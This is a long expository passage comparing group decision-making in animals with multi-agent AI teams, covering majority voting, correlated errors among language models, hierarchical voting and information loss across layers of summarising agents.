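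The factor of 1.25 comes from using a median. If the group averaged its estimates instead, the factor would be 1, and the leader of nine would need a spread below 0.33 times the others' to beat the group. The median is still safer for AI workers, because a single misread unit can ruin an average but will barely move a median.

Katsikopoulos and King (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, reached a seemingly very different conclusion. They simulated groups of 3 to 15 animals choosing between two options and found that in one-off decisions the best-informed member was almost always at least as accurate as the majority. This was because they drew each animal's accuracy from a wide distribution. When the average was 50%, about half the animals were wrong more often than right, which breaks Condorcet's premise. Larger groups were also more likely to include one excellent member. When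 the average was 90%, the majority did as well as the best-informed member.

Identifying the expert is a harder problem. Katsikopoulos and King tried to allow for this by having members copy the leader only some of the time, but members that didn't copy it chose the opposite option. With a competent leader and little copying, the vote was therefore right just 27% of the time. This is an odd way to model ignorance, because members that can't identify the expert have no reason to consistently choose against it. Katsikopoulos and King also simulated repeated decisions, in which groups switched between following and pooling according to past results, and nearly always ended up pooling. The switching rule therefore favoured pooling, but this is only indirect evidence that pooling was more accurate.

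Developers of AI teams can identify an expert much more easily than baboons can, because they can give every model the same thousand questions and mark the answers. This strengthens the case for a leader in AI teams, as long as the test questions resemble the real work.

### A few informed members

An informed minority can also guide a group without anyone knowing who is informed. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated animals that keep a minimum distance from one another and otherwise move towards their neighbours and line up with them. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction, which they balance against moving with their neighbours. The rest have no preference and can't tell which animals are informed.

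The group's accuracy rose steeply with the proportion of informed animals and then levelled off. Larger groups needed a smaller proportion to reach the same accuracy. In groups of 50 with five informed members, the group was more accurate when those five gave more weight to their own direction, but it was also more likely to break apart, because informed animals that ignore their neighbours may leave them behind.

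When informed animals preferred different directions, the simulated groups took the average if the directions were similar and chose one if they were very different. Researchers who tracked baboons and guineafowl later found the same pattern. In a group of 100, six informed animals could prevail over five that preferred another direction, although none of them could count votes or knew whether it was in the majority. The decision was in effect a vote among eleven animals, and that is the number to use in the jury theorem, because the other 89 kept the group together but added nothing to its accuracy.

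*Group performance is maximized by hierarchical competence distribution* (Zafeiris and Vicsek, 2013) suggests why such groups might be common. Its model assumes that competence takes resources, and was used to find the mix of members that solves the group's problem with the fewest resources. The best groups had a few highly competent members that mostly relied on themselves and many less competent ones that readily followed their neighbours. They outperformed groups with the same average competence in which everyone was equally good. This result depends on competence taking a lot of resources, which has a parallel in AI, where strong models usually cost more to run than weak ones.

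AI agents don't follow an informed minority as readily as Couzin's simulated animals do. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent in each team had the expert answers. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was about 80% larger than that agent's alone, and telling the others who the expert was made no real difference. The gap widened as teams grew from two agents to eight, whereas larger groups of Couzin's animals needed a smaller proportion of experts.

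The likely explanation is that an uninformed fish in the simulation has no preferred direction, while a language model asked for a ranking will produce one even if it has no relevant knowledge. Pappu and colleagues found that the non-experts tended to propose compromises between their own rankings and the expert's. The test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small, old models, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

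### What carries over to AI teams

The cost model applies only when members have their own interests, so it is of little use for a team whose agents all serve one user. But if nine assistants arrange a call for nine different people, the median of the preferred times minimizes total inconvenience, for the same reason as in a grazing herd.

The accuracy results depend on far fewer assumptions. Condorcet's theorem and the expert-leader condition hold for birds, people or programs if their errors are independent and they are trying to answer the same question. The results apply to nine workers estimating how long a software job will take as well as to nine animals with large errors.

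The two-thirds threshold is easy to misapply here. Suppose nine agents vote on whether a piece of code is safe to release, and releasing bad code does twice as much harm as holding back good code. Because the votes are now evidence about a fact, the team should release the code whenever the probability that it is good exceeds two thirds, which doesn't necessarily require two thirds of the votes. If each agent is right 70% of the time and good and bad code are equally common, a five-to-four vote in favour already makes that probability 70%, so a simple majority is enough. If releasing bad code does ten times as much harm, the probability must exceed 91%, and the team needs six votes.

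### Votes among AI models

Recent tests of voting among AI models have produced much smaller gains than the jury theorem suggests. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 3,076 medical exam questions to twelve models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, used small models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, and tested every panel of three from the five best judges. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested nine small models. Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of four deliberately unequal models on standard AI benchmarks.

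| Voters | Plain majority vote | Best single member |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, medical questions (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| The six smaller models among them | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Best panel of three small judges (Laddha and colleagues) | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Three classifiers of meeting speakers (*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*) | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Nine small models (*A Jury, Not an Electorate*) | about 63% | 75.0% |
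| Four unequal models, broad knowledge test MMLU Pro (Pappu and colleagues) | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| Four unequal models, very hard test Humanity's Last Exam (Pappu and colleagues) | 14.0% | 29.0% |

The vote is clearly less accurate than the best member where the members differ most in ability. If one agent is right 90% of the time and eight others 60% of the time, a majority of the nine is right only about 80% of the time, even when their errors are independent, because the weaker agents can outvote the strong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, most members were wrong on most questions, so the competence premise failed as well.

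The three meeting classifiers were similarly accurate (84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%), so unequal ability can't explain their results. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it gained only one point over the best of them. All three used the same underlying model with different inputs, so they made many of the same mistakes. The twelve medical models had an average accuracy of about 82%. Twelve independent voters that accurate would have been right about 99% of the time, but the models fell well short of that even though they came from six providers.

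Some of the comparisons are a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows in advance which model will do best. The four leading medical models were too close to separate statistically. A hospital that had picked one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would have scored 86.8%, below the vote of all twelve, but at about a seventieth of the price. Even when Nananukul and Kejriwal chose the best possible committee after seeing the results, it had four members and reached only 89.4%, at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model.

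Giving better members more weight can recover much of what a plain vote loses. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimated each model's reliability without using the correct answers, and its weighted vote reached 76.9%, two points above the best member. Nearly all the gain came from school mathematics problems, where the model that was strongest overall was weak. When Pappu and colleagues let agents abstain and told them which member was likely to know the answer, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 14% to 31%. That gain depends on information about individual questions that most teams won't have.

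Results in forecasting are also mixed. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that no combination of all the models, or of the top three, beat the best single model. The top three's combined predictions had a correlation of about 0.69 with the outcomes, compared with 0.74 for the best model alone. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to use four different models. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that three models chosen for their different styles of reasoning predicted events better than a vote of 25, at about a fifth of the cost.

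For ants and bees, a larger vote also takes longer. Conradt and Roper describe ants that lower their quorum in harsh conditions, when finding a new nest quickly matters more than finding the best one. AI agents can vote in parallel, so a larger vote mostly takes more computing rather than more time. Polling all twelve medical models cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one and was no more accurate. Anyone planning a team of voters should first test its strongest member alone on the same questions.

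## When the members make the same mistake

Nine workers can all report the same wrong tax rate because they read the same outdated web page. The jury theorem excludes such cases by assuming that errors are independent. But animals in a group see the same landmarks and hear the same noises, and AI agents often share documents, instructions and training data. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) analyzes how a majority vote performs when the members share part of their information.

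### Private and shared cues

In Kao and Couzin's model, a group chooses between two options using two cues. Each animal observes the private cue separately, so one may get it right while its neighbour gets it wrong. The shared cue looks the same to everyone, so it misleads either all of its followers or none of them. Each animal follows the private cue with probability *p* and the shared cue otherwise, and the group takes the majority's choice.

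Suppose both cues are right 70% of the time and each animal uses the private one 60% of the time. In a group of 100, about 60 animals follow the private cue, and about 42 of them vote for the correct option. The other 40 or so follow the shared cue and all vote the same way, so they decide the outcome even though they are a minority. The correct option wins by about 82 votes to 18 if the shared cue is right, and loses by about 42 to 58 if it is wrong.

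A large group can overrule a wrong shared cue only if more than half of its members have correct private information. If the private cue is right with probability *r*, this means that *p* × *r* must exceed 1/2, or

*p* > 1/(2*r*)

If a private cue is 70% reliable, the group's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows only if the animals use that cue more than 71% of the time. Below that threshold, a very large group is right only as often as the shared cue.

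| Group size | Accuracy when the shared cue is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall accuracy | Independent voters, each 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 42.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 38.1% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 98.8% | 31.0% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 20.8% | 76.2% | 98.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 5% | about 72% | over 99.9% |

In this example, accuracy peaks at nine members. As the group grows from one member to nine, it gets much better at using a correct shared cue and only somewhat worse at resisting a wrong one. Beyond nine, adding members barely improves its use of a correct cue but can still make it much worse at resisting a wrong one. Small groups sometimes escape a wrong shared cue because, by chance, unusually many of their members have correct private information. Kao and Couzin later found that dividing a large group into subgroups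 can recover some of this benefit, in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (2019).

The nine members are as accurate as three independent voters, so their effective group size is three. For 101 members, the effective size is barely more than one.

Members can also fail together without following the same cue. In Kao and Couzin's second model, each fish samples an odour separately, but the current makes the odour more or less reliable for the whole shoal at once. Suppose each fish is right 90% of the time in good conditions and 40% in bad ones, and conditions are good 70% of the time. A very large shoal is right whenever conditions are good and wrong whenever they are bad, so it is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% for a single fish.

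Trick questions can do the same to AI agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that, as a team grows, the failure rate of its majority vote approaches the share of questions that each agent is more likely to get wrong than right. If a fifth of the questions are like this, adding more votes won't raise the team's accuracy much above 80%.

It is unclear how often real animals face this problem. Kao and Couzin calculated that, if animals use each cue in proportion to its reliability, accuracy keeps rising with group size for only 18% of the possible pairs of reliabilities. That calculation treats all pairs as equally common, which may not be true in nature. Animals might also learn to avoid the problem. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* (Kao, Miller and colleagues, 2014) simulated animals that decided together and learned from the results.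 They came to rely more on the private cue, although none of them could tell which cue was shared. A developer could imitate this by adjusting how much workers rely on each source according to whether the team's final answers were right.

Sending members to different sources isn't always better, though. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012) simulated groups whose members check cues one at a time and decide using the first one that separates the options. When every member checked the cues in the same, ideal order, a group of any size was only as accurate as one member. Members that checked cues in random order were individually less accurate, but moderately large groups of them beat the ideal-order groups when the cues were of similar quality. When the cues differed greatly in quality, even a group of 100 random-order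 members was less accurate than one member that used the ideal order.

If ten newspapers have covered a merger about equally well, an orchestrator should therefore give each worker a different newspaper. If the question is about a tax rate that the tax authority publishes, the orchestrator should send one worker to the authority's page and may not need the other workers.

### How discussion can filter out shared errors

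The animals in Kao and Couzin's model vote once, without influencing one another. In *The wisdom of stalemates*, Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020) simulated groups whose members exchange opinions before deciding. Each animal has about five neighbours. At each step, a random animal adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. This continues until the whole group agrees, or until no animal would change its opinion and the group is stuck without a decision.

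Among the groups that agreed, accuracy kept rising with group size, even in conditions where a large group voting by simple majority would have followed the shared cue. In the earlier example, when the shared cue is right, the group starts with a split of about 82 to 18, and the minority soon switches sides. When the cue is wrong, the group starts at about 42 to 58, which is close enough to even that it often fails to agree. The groups that fail to agree are therefore mostly ones that would have chosen wrongly, which raises accuracy among the rest.

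Stalemates are more common in large groups whose members each listen to a few close neighbours. These groups are also the most accurate when they do agree, but Winklmayr and colleagues measure accuracy only for decisions that a group reaches, so stalemates don't lower it. A shoal hiding in seagrass can safely stay put, while a shoal under attack may be better off fleeing in either direction. Networks the researchers reconstructed from real shoals fit this. The fish moved closer together after detecting a chemical alarm signal, which in the simulation made agreement more likely but less accurate.

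An AI team can get a similar filter without discussion by requiring a larger majority. Suppose the nine members in the example decide only when at least seven agree. They reach a decision 62% of the time, and 90.5% of those decisions are right, compared with 78.4% under a simple majority. The orchestrator can look for more evidence on the undecided cases.

Asking the same workers again is riskier. Winklmayr and colleagues found that a stuck group usually needed no more than two fresh rounds of information to agree, but in a full new round the shared cue may be right even if it was wrong before. An outdated web page stays outdated each time it is read, so a team that keeps rereading it until enough workers agree will probably agree on the wrong rate.

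The filter also works only if members use enough private information to disagree. If members used the private cue only 10% of the time, a wrong shared cue would give the wrong option a majority of about 93 to 7. The group would agree quickly, and its near-unanimity would look like strong evidence.

### An error planted in one agent or in all of them

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared shared and isolated errors in AI teams. They built six kinds of team, including a hierarchy, a debate, a parallel vote and a mesh, and ran each with three Qwen models. The teams answered questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers planted a factual error, such as a changed name or date, either in the input shared by all the agents or in the input of one agent.

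Accuracy averaged over the six kinds of team fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error reached all the agents, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached one. The shared error lowered accuracy more in every combination of model and team, including the hierarchies.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. The largest of the three models was the most accurate before the researchers planted any errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when their members shared an error. The design of the team seems to matter more. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked in rounds of feedback.

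In the experiment, a shared error also reaches more agents, so some of the extra damage may come from the number of misinformed agents rather than from the error being the same. Giving every agent a different error would separate the two effects.

Yu and colleagues also developed a method, called REPA, for predicting how strongly a team will respond to an error from measurements of its individual agents. They run each question twice, with and without the planted error, and another AI model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, fabricated content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Two relationships are then fitted for each agent:

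change in input = *A* × (changes in the source and in the messages from earlier agents)

change in output = *M* × change in input

*A* describes how errors combine as they enter the agent, and *M* describes how much of them the agent passes on. Both are tables of numbers because one kind of error can turn into another. To predict the whole team's response, REPA starts with the planted error and applies *A* and *M* to each agent in the order the agents work.

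A made-up example with one kind of error shows why shared errors are so damaging. Three agents work in sequence, and each passes on half of any change in its input. If a change of 0.4 reaches only the first agent, the three outputs change by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the same change also reaches the second and third agents directly, adding to what they receive from the agent before them, the outputs change by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The final output changes seven times as much, even though each agent still passes on half of any change in its input.

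REPA ranked cases well by how strongly the team would respond. Its rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the intermediate steps. It predicted the size of the response much less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the alternatives. The model that scored the changes for these predictions also received information about the planted error, with instructions not to treat it as evidence, so its scores may not be fully objective.

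The method may still be useful for repairs. The researchers disabled agents in the teams, then restored one agent's original instructions. When they used REPA to choose that agent, accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of an intact team.

### How often language models share mistakes

Planted errors show what a shared mistake does to a team, but not how often models make the same mistake when none is planted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from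 different companies.

Some of that agreement may come from the questions, because models with little else in common can choose the same plausible wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how likely the other models in their set of 38 were to choose each wrong answer. Pairs of models still shared more mistakes than these estimates predicted. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because if all nine workers choose the same wrong answer, the team gets it wrong whether or not they learned from the same text.

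In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared mistakes reduce a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

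Kohli's title refers to a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

*n*₍eff₎ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

Here *φ* is the average correlation between two members' errors. In Kohli's panel it was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when different small models made rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 estimates equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

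This number can overstate the effective group size. In the two-cue example the correlation is 0.16, so the formula gives 3.9 votes for nine members, although they are only as accurate as three independent voters. For 101 members it gives 5.9 votes, although they are barely more accurate than one. The formula also can never show a vote becoming less accurate as members join.

Kohli's results also depend on what counts as a mistake. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and a third of the sentence pairs were drawn from those the annotators disagreed on most. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore come from reading ambiguous sentences in the same way as each other but differently from most people.

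In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks with clearer answers, such as whether a program works. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the voters share. The correlation between the hidden scores of models from different families was about 0.6. At that correlation, if each agent is right 80% of the time, their formula limits the accuracy of a majority vote to about 86%, however many agents vote. For repeated votes by the same model, the correlation was typically close to 1, so asking it again was almost useless.

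### Whether mixing models helps

Using models from different companies is an unreliable remedy, because the company is a poor guide to whether two models will make different mistakes. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested an auditor from Google's Gemma family on the work of Qwen models. The Gemma model's errors were closer to those of the larger Qwen model than the two Qwen models' errors were to each other.

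Other tests did find a difference between model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes by the standard formula, but together they still beat every individual judge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Giving the same model a fresh context made no clear difference.

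The effects on accuracy are just as mixed. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that eight agents using a mix of models beat the best single-model team by up to 14 points on a test of formal logic. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixed teams still had the same shared failures in code review, hiring and peer review.

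Giving the members different instructions is an easier way to seek variety, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to have copies of one model solve competition mathematics problems by different strategies, such as working backwards. Their vote did not improve as expected.

Developers would do better to measure which models make different mistakes on the kind of question they need answered. In the fact-checking study, the gain from replacing one judge's verdicts with those of a second stage ranged from 3 points, where the two made the most similar errors, to 10 points, where their errors were least alike. With only six combinations, this is suggestive at best. Tieman and Markou screen models without marked answers by compressing two models' responses together. The more patterns the responses share, the smaller the file. The pairs that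 differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their responses did not predict this excess agreement.

### What an orchestrator can do about shared errors

A mixed team may contain the right answer without reporting it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so an orchestrator that always recognized the right answer would beat both the vote and the best model. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so the hard part is choosing the right answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that a varied team beats a uniform one only if whatever selects among its answers is good enough.

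An orchestrator that counts votes as if they were independent will be far too confident. The table gives the chance that the majority among nine workers is right in the two-cue example, assuming both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Vote | Independent workers | Workers with a shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 70% | 52% |
| 6 to 3 | 93% | 65% |
| 7 to 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 8 to 1 | over 99% | 94% |
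| 9 to 0 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A six-to-three vote by independent workers was enough to overrule an orchestrator that is right 80% of the time on its own evidence. If the workers share a cue, the orchestrator should give way only to a vote of at least seven to two.

If the orchestrator has read the same outdated page as the workers, its agreement adds nothing. Using the same model has a similar effect even when the sources differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, so it tends to approve the errors that a vote can't remove. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that repeated checks by one model help only up to a limit set by its blind spots, and recommends using a different model, source or tool instead.

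In these cases the orchestrator hides the shared error. The user gets one confident answer and can't see that nine reports came from one web page, or that the workers split five to four. If the orchestrator reported the vote and the number of separate sources, the user could at least see the problem. An orchestrator can also create shared errors, because a mistake in its instructions reaches every worker, much like the errors Yu and colleagues planted in the shared input.

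But an orchestrator can also prevent shared errors, since it decides what each worker reads. If it raised the use of private sources in the two-cue example from 60% to 80%, the accuracy of nine workers would rise from 78.4% to 86.4%. Adding workers at 60% could never achieve that. The change would also put the team above the 71% threshold, so adding workers would eventually help again.

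## What is lost between layers of management

An orchestrator with nine workers can read all nine answers. It can also appoint three managers, give each of them three workers and read only the managers' reports. Some animal groups have a similar structure. In schools of 12 to 70 fish, researchers have found subgroups of two to five that move semi-independently. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* models how such a group might decide. Each subgroup takes a majority vote, and the group then takes a majority vote of the subgroups' decisions. The fish studies do not show that fish decide this way.

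Suppose each of the nine agents is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A group of three is then right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of three such groups is right with the probability

3 × 0.784² × 0.216 + 0.784³ = 88.0%

A direct vote of all nine agents is right 90.1% of the time. The two-step vote does worse because a minority can win it. Four agents beat five if two of them are in one group and two are in another, because they win both groups by two votes to one. This happens in 27 of the 126 ways to place four agents among nine, so the minority wins about a fifth of all five-to-four splits. It overturns a right majority in 3.7% of decisions and a wrong one in only 1.6%.

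Kao and Couzin measure the loss by effective group size, the size of a simple majority-voting group that would be equally accurate. Seven independent agents would be 87.4% accurate, so an accuracy of 88.0% corresponds to an effective group size of about seven and a half. In large groups, accuracy is close to 100% with or without the loss, so the loss is easier to see in effective group size than in percentages.

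| Agents, each 70% accurate | Direct vote | Two-step vote | Effective group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, as three groups of three | 90.1% | 88.0% | about 7.5 |
| 15, as five groups of three | 95.0% | 92.9% | about 12 |
| 25, as five groups of five | 98.3% | 96.7% | about 19 |

How the agents are divided matters less than whether they are divided at all. Fifteen agents also score 92.9% when split into three groups of five. Kao and Couzin found that the worst arrangement has about as many groups as there are members in each group, and Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, proved this for large electorates. They also proved that a direct vote is more accurate than a vote with any number of layers if all voters are equally accurate, independent and right more than half the time. Each extra layer lets a smaller minority win. With groups of three, 4 votes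 out of 9 can be enough, then 8 out of 27 with one more layer and 16 out of 81 with another.

An AI manager can avoid this loss by reporting the vote count instead of the verdict. If the three managers report "two to one", "two to one" and "zero to three", the orchestrator can add up the votes and get the same result as a direct vote.

Layers can help when some workers fail to answer. Böttcher and Kernell found that layered votes often do better than direct votes when both abstention and accuracy differ between groups. Suppose three groups of nine workers each read a different source. Two of the sources are good but hard to open, so only three workers in each of those groups answer, with 70% accuracy. All nine workers in the third group answer, but with only 40% accuracy. A direct vote of the 15 answers is right about 56% of the time, because the bad source supplies most of the votes. If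 each group instead casts one vote for its majority answer, the result is right about 70% of the time.

### When losing votes helps

Splitting a large group can also make it more accurate when its members share a misleading cue, because the group then behaves like a smaller one. Kao and Couzin applied their two-cue model to 51 animals that used a private cue 60% of the time and a shared cue otherwise. The private cue was right 65% of the time, and the shared cue was no better than a coin toss. An undivided group was most accurate with five members. Dividing the 51 animals into a block of 45 and six lone members, with one vote for the block and one for each lone member, cut the effective group size to 18.4 and made the group more accurate.

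This works only if members rely so little on the private cue that accuracy peaks at some group size, and if the group is already larger than that. In the earlier example with two cues, each right 70% of the time, accuracy peaked at nine members. Splitting nine members into groups of three barely changes accuracy (from 78.4% to 78.3%), but splitting 25 into groups of five raises it from 76.2% to 77.1%. The same split of 25 lowers the accuracy of independent voters.

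Fish may need a large shoal for protection from predators, and subgroups could let them stay in one and still decide well. A developer has no such reason to keep 25 workers, and polling only nine is more accurate and costs about a third as much.

The benefit is larger when workers who share a source are in the same group. Suppose five workers all report what one web page says, and the page is right 70% of the time. Six others use separate sources and are each right 70% of the time. A direct majority vote of the eleven is right 73% of the time. If the five form one group and the others form two groups of three, a majority vote of the three groups is right 85% of the time, because a wrong page then decides only one of the three votes. Counting the page as a single vote alongside the other six workers raises this to 87%.

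### Findings that never reach the top

Managers in AI teams often write summaries instead of counting votes. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models what happens to *N* separate findings, such as facts from *N* web pages, as they move up a tree of agents. Each agent above the bottom reads *b* items and writes one summary. The chance that a particular item gets into the summary is

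*r* = *C* × *b*⁻ᵟ

Here *C* is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and *δ* describes how quickly that chance falls as the agent has more to read.

In a flat arrangement, one agent reads all *N* findings, and the expected number that survive is *C* × *N*¹⁻ᵟ. With *k* layers of summaries, each agent reads only *b* items, where *b*ᵏ = *N*. But a finding now has to survive *k* summaries, and the chance of that is

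(*C* × *b*⁻ᵟ)ᵏ = *C*ᵏ × (*b*ᵏ)⁻ᵟ = *C*ᵏ × *N*⁻ᵟ

Multiplying by *N* gives the yield, the expected number of findings that reach the top:

*Y* = *C*ᵏ × *N*¹⁻ᵟ

In this model, splitting up work doesn't reduce the total penalty for crowding. Developers often split work so that each agent has less to read, and each agent does then overlook less. But every finding must pass through more agents, and their penalties multiply to exactly what one agent would incur by reading everything. Each extra layer also multiplies the yield by *C* again, and *C* is at most 1.

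Managers also have to understand their instructions. If a brief from one agent to another is understood with probability *μ*, a tree with *k* layers has *k* − 1 such briefs between the top and the bottom, and the yield becomes

*Y* = *C*ᵏ × *μ*ᵏ⁻¹ × *N*¹⁻ᵟ

Rong He estimated all three constants from existing records of AI agents. For *C*, Rong He used 16,082 cases where a research agent received search results and wrote its next message. A result counted as carried forward if that message included its web address or the distinctive words of its title. When a search returned a single result, the agent carried it forward 57.1% of the time. For *δ*, Rong He followed 98,768 web addresses through 600 research sessions and found that an agent was less likely to use an address if it arrived when the context was already crowded. The estimate of *δ* was 0.34.

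About one brief in sixteen went wrong, a success rate of 93.9%. This figure comes from 1,012 team records that human experts or AI systems had labelled for coordination failures. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from one of the five team designs, because the number of briefs hardly varied in most of the others.

Each extra layer therefore multiplies the yield by 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536. Two layers keep 53.6% of what a flat agent keeps, three keep 28.7% and four keep 15.4%. The formula predicts that about 12 out of 100 findings survive with one layer, 6 with two and 3 with three.

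### Why two or three layers may still be best

The same model gives a reason to have managers. A worker's context, including any mistakes, disappears when the worker finishes. The orchestrator's context lasts for the whole task, and removing an item from it means the language model has to reprocess everything after that item. A flat orchestrator takes in all *N* findings, while one at the top of *k* layers takes in only *b* summaries. If each summary is wrong with probability *ε*, the layered orchestrator's context stays free of errors with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵇ.

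The table multiplies this probability by the relative yield, for an error rate of 2%.

| Layers of summaries | Yield relative to flat | Error-free context, 100 findings | Product | Error-free context, 10,000 findings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 100% | 13% | 13% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 82% | **44%** | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 91% | 26% | 65% | **19%** |
| 4 | 15.4% | 94% | 14% | 82% | 13% |

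Two layers are best for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and only nine for 10¹⁶.

This argument depends on two assumptions that favor it. One is that a single wrong item ruins the orchestrator's context, which Rong He acknowledges is too harsh. The other is that a manager's summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. But a manager that reads ten findings has ten chances to pick up a mistake, and it may well pass the mistake on. Managers protect the orchestrator only to the extent that they leave mistakes out of their summaries. If they passed on every mistake, an orchestrator with ten managers would have an error-free context only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time, the same as in the flat arrangement.

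*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) makes a separate theoretical case for depth. It studies a model that can call a copy of itself to solve part of a problem and get back only the answer. It proves that, by nesting such calls deeply, a model with a working context of a given length can solve problems whose computing time grows exponentially with that length. No method that stays within one context can do this, and a single level of calls only matches the best of those methods. But the proof assumes that every answer is correct and comes back intact, so in Rong He's terms nothing is lost between layers. That condition can hold for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a chess move loses by force, but usually not for a summary of forty web pages.

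Tests of deeper nesting are scarce. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, had two models split up long texts in this way, using either one or two levels of calls. On a test that requires combining information from the whole text, DeepSeek v3.2's score fell from 42.1% to 33.7% with the second level, and Kimi K2's fell from 60% to 55%. Each condition was run once on 20 questions, so these gaps amount to about two questions for DeepSeek and one for Kimi. The running times are clearer evidence against the second level. On a simple search task, DeepSeek v3.2 took 89 seconds with one level and 345 with two.

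### When agents delegate

Rong He examined 7,244 sessions of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found that the agent delegated in only 7.8% of them. When it did, it usually created one worker at a time. No worker created workers of its own, so no session had more than one layer of workers.

Agents mostly delegated early in a session, so they do not seem to have done it to relieve a crowded context. Among agents that had not yet delegated, each doubling of the amount already in the context lowered the odds of delegating in the next round by about 3%. Some of this pattern may come from the tasks, since a session that has run for a long time without delegation may be one that never needed it. Counting tool calls per session gives misleading results. Sessions with more calls were more likely to include delegation, but the totals included the workers' own calls. When Rong He counted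 only the calls made before the agent delegated, the relationship reversed, because an agent that delegates in its third round has had little time to make any.

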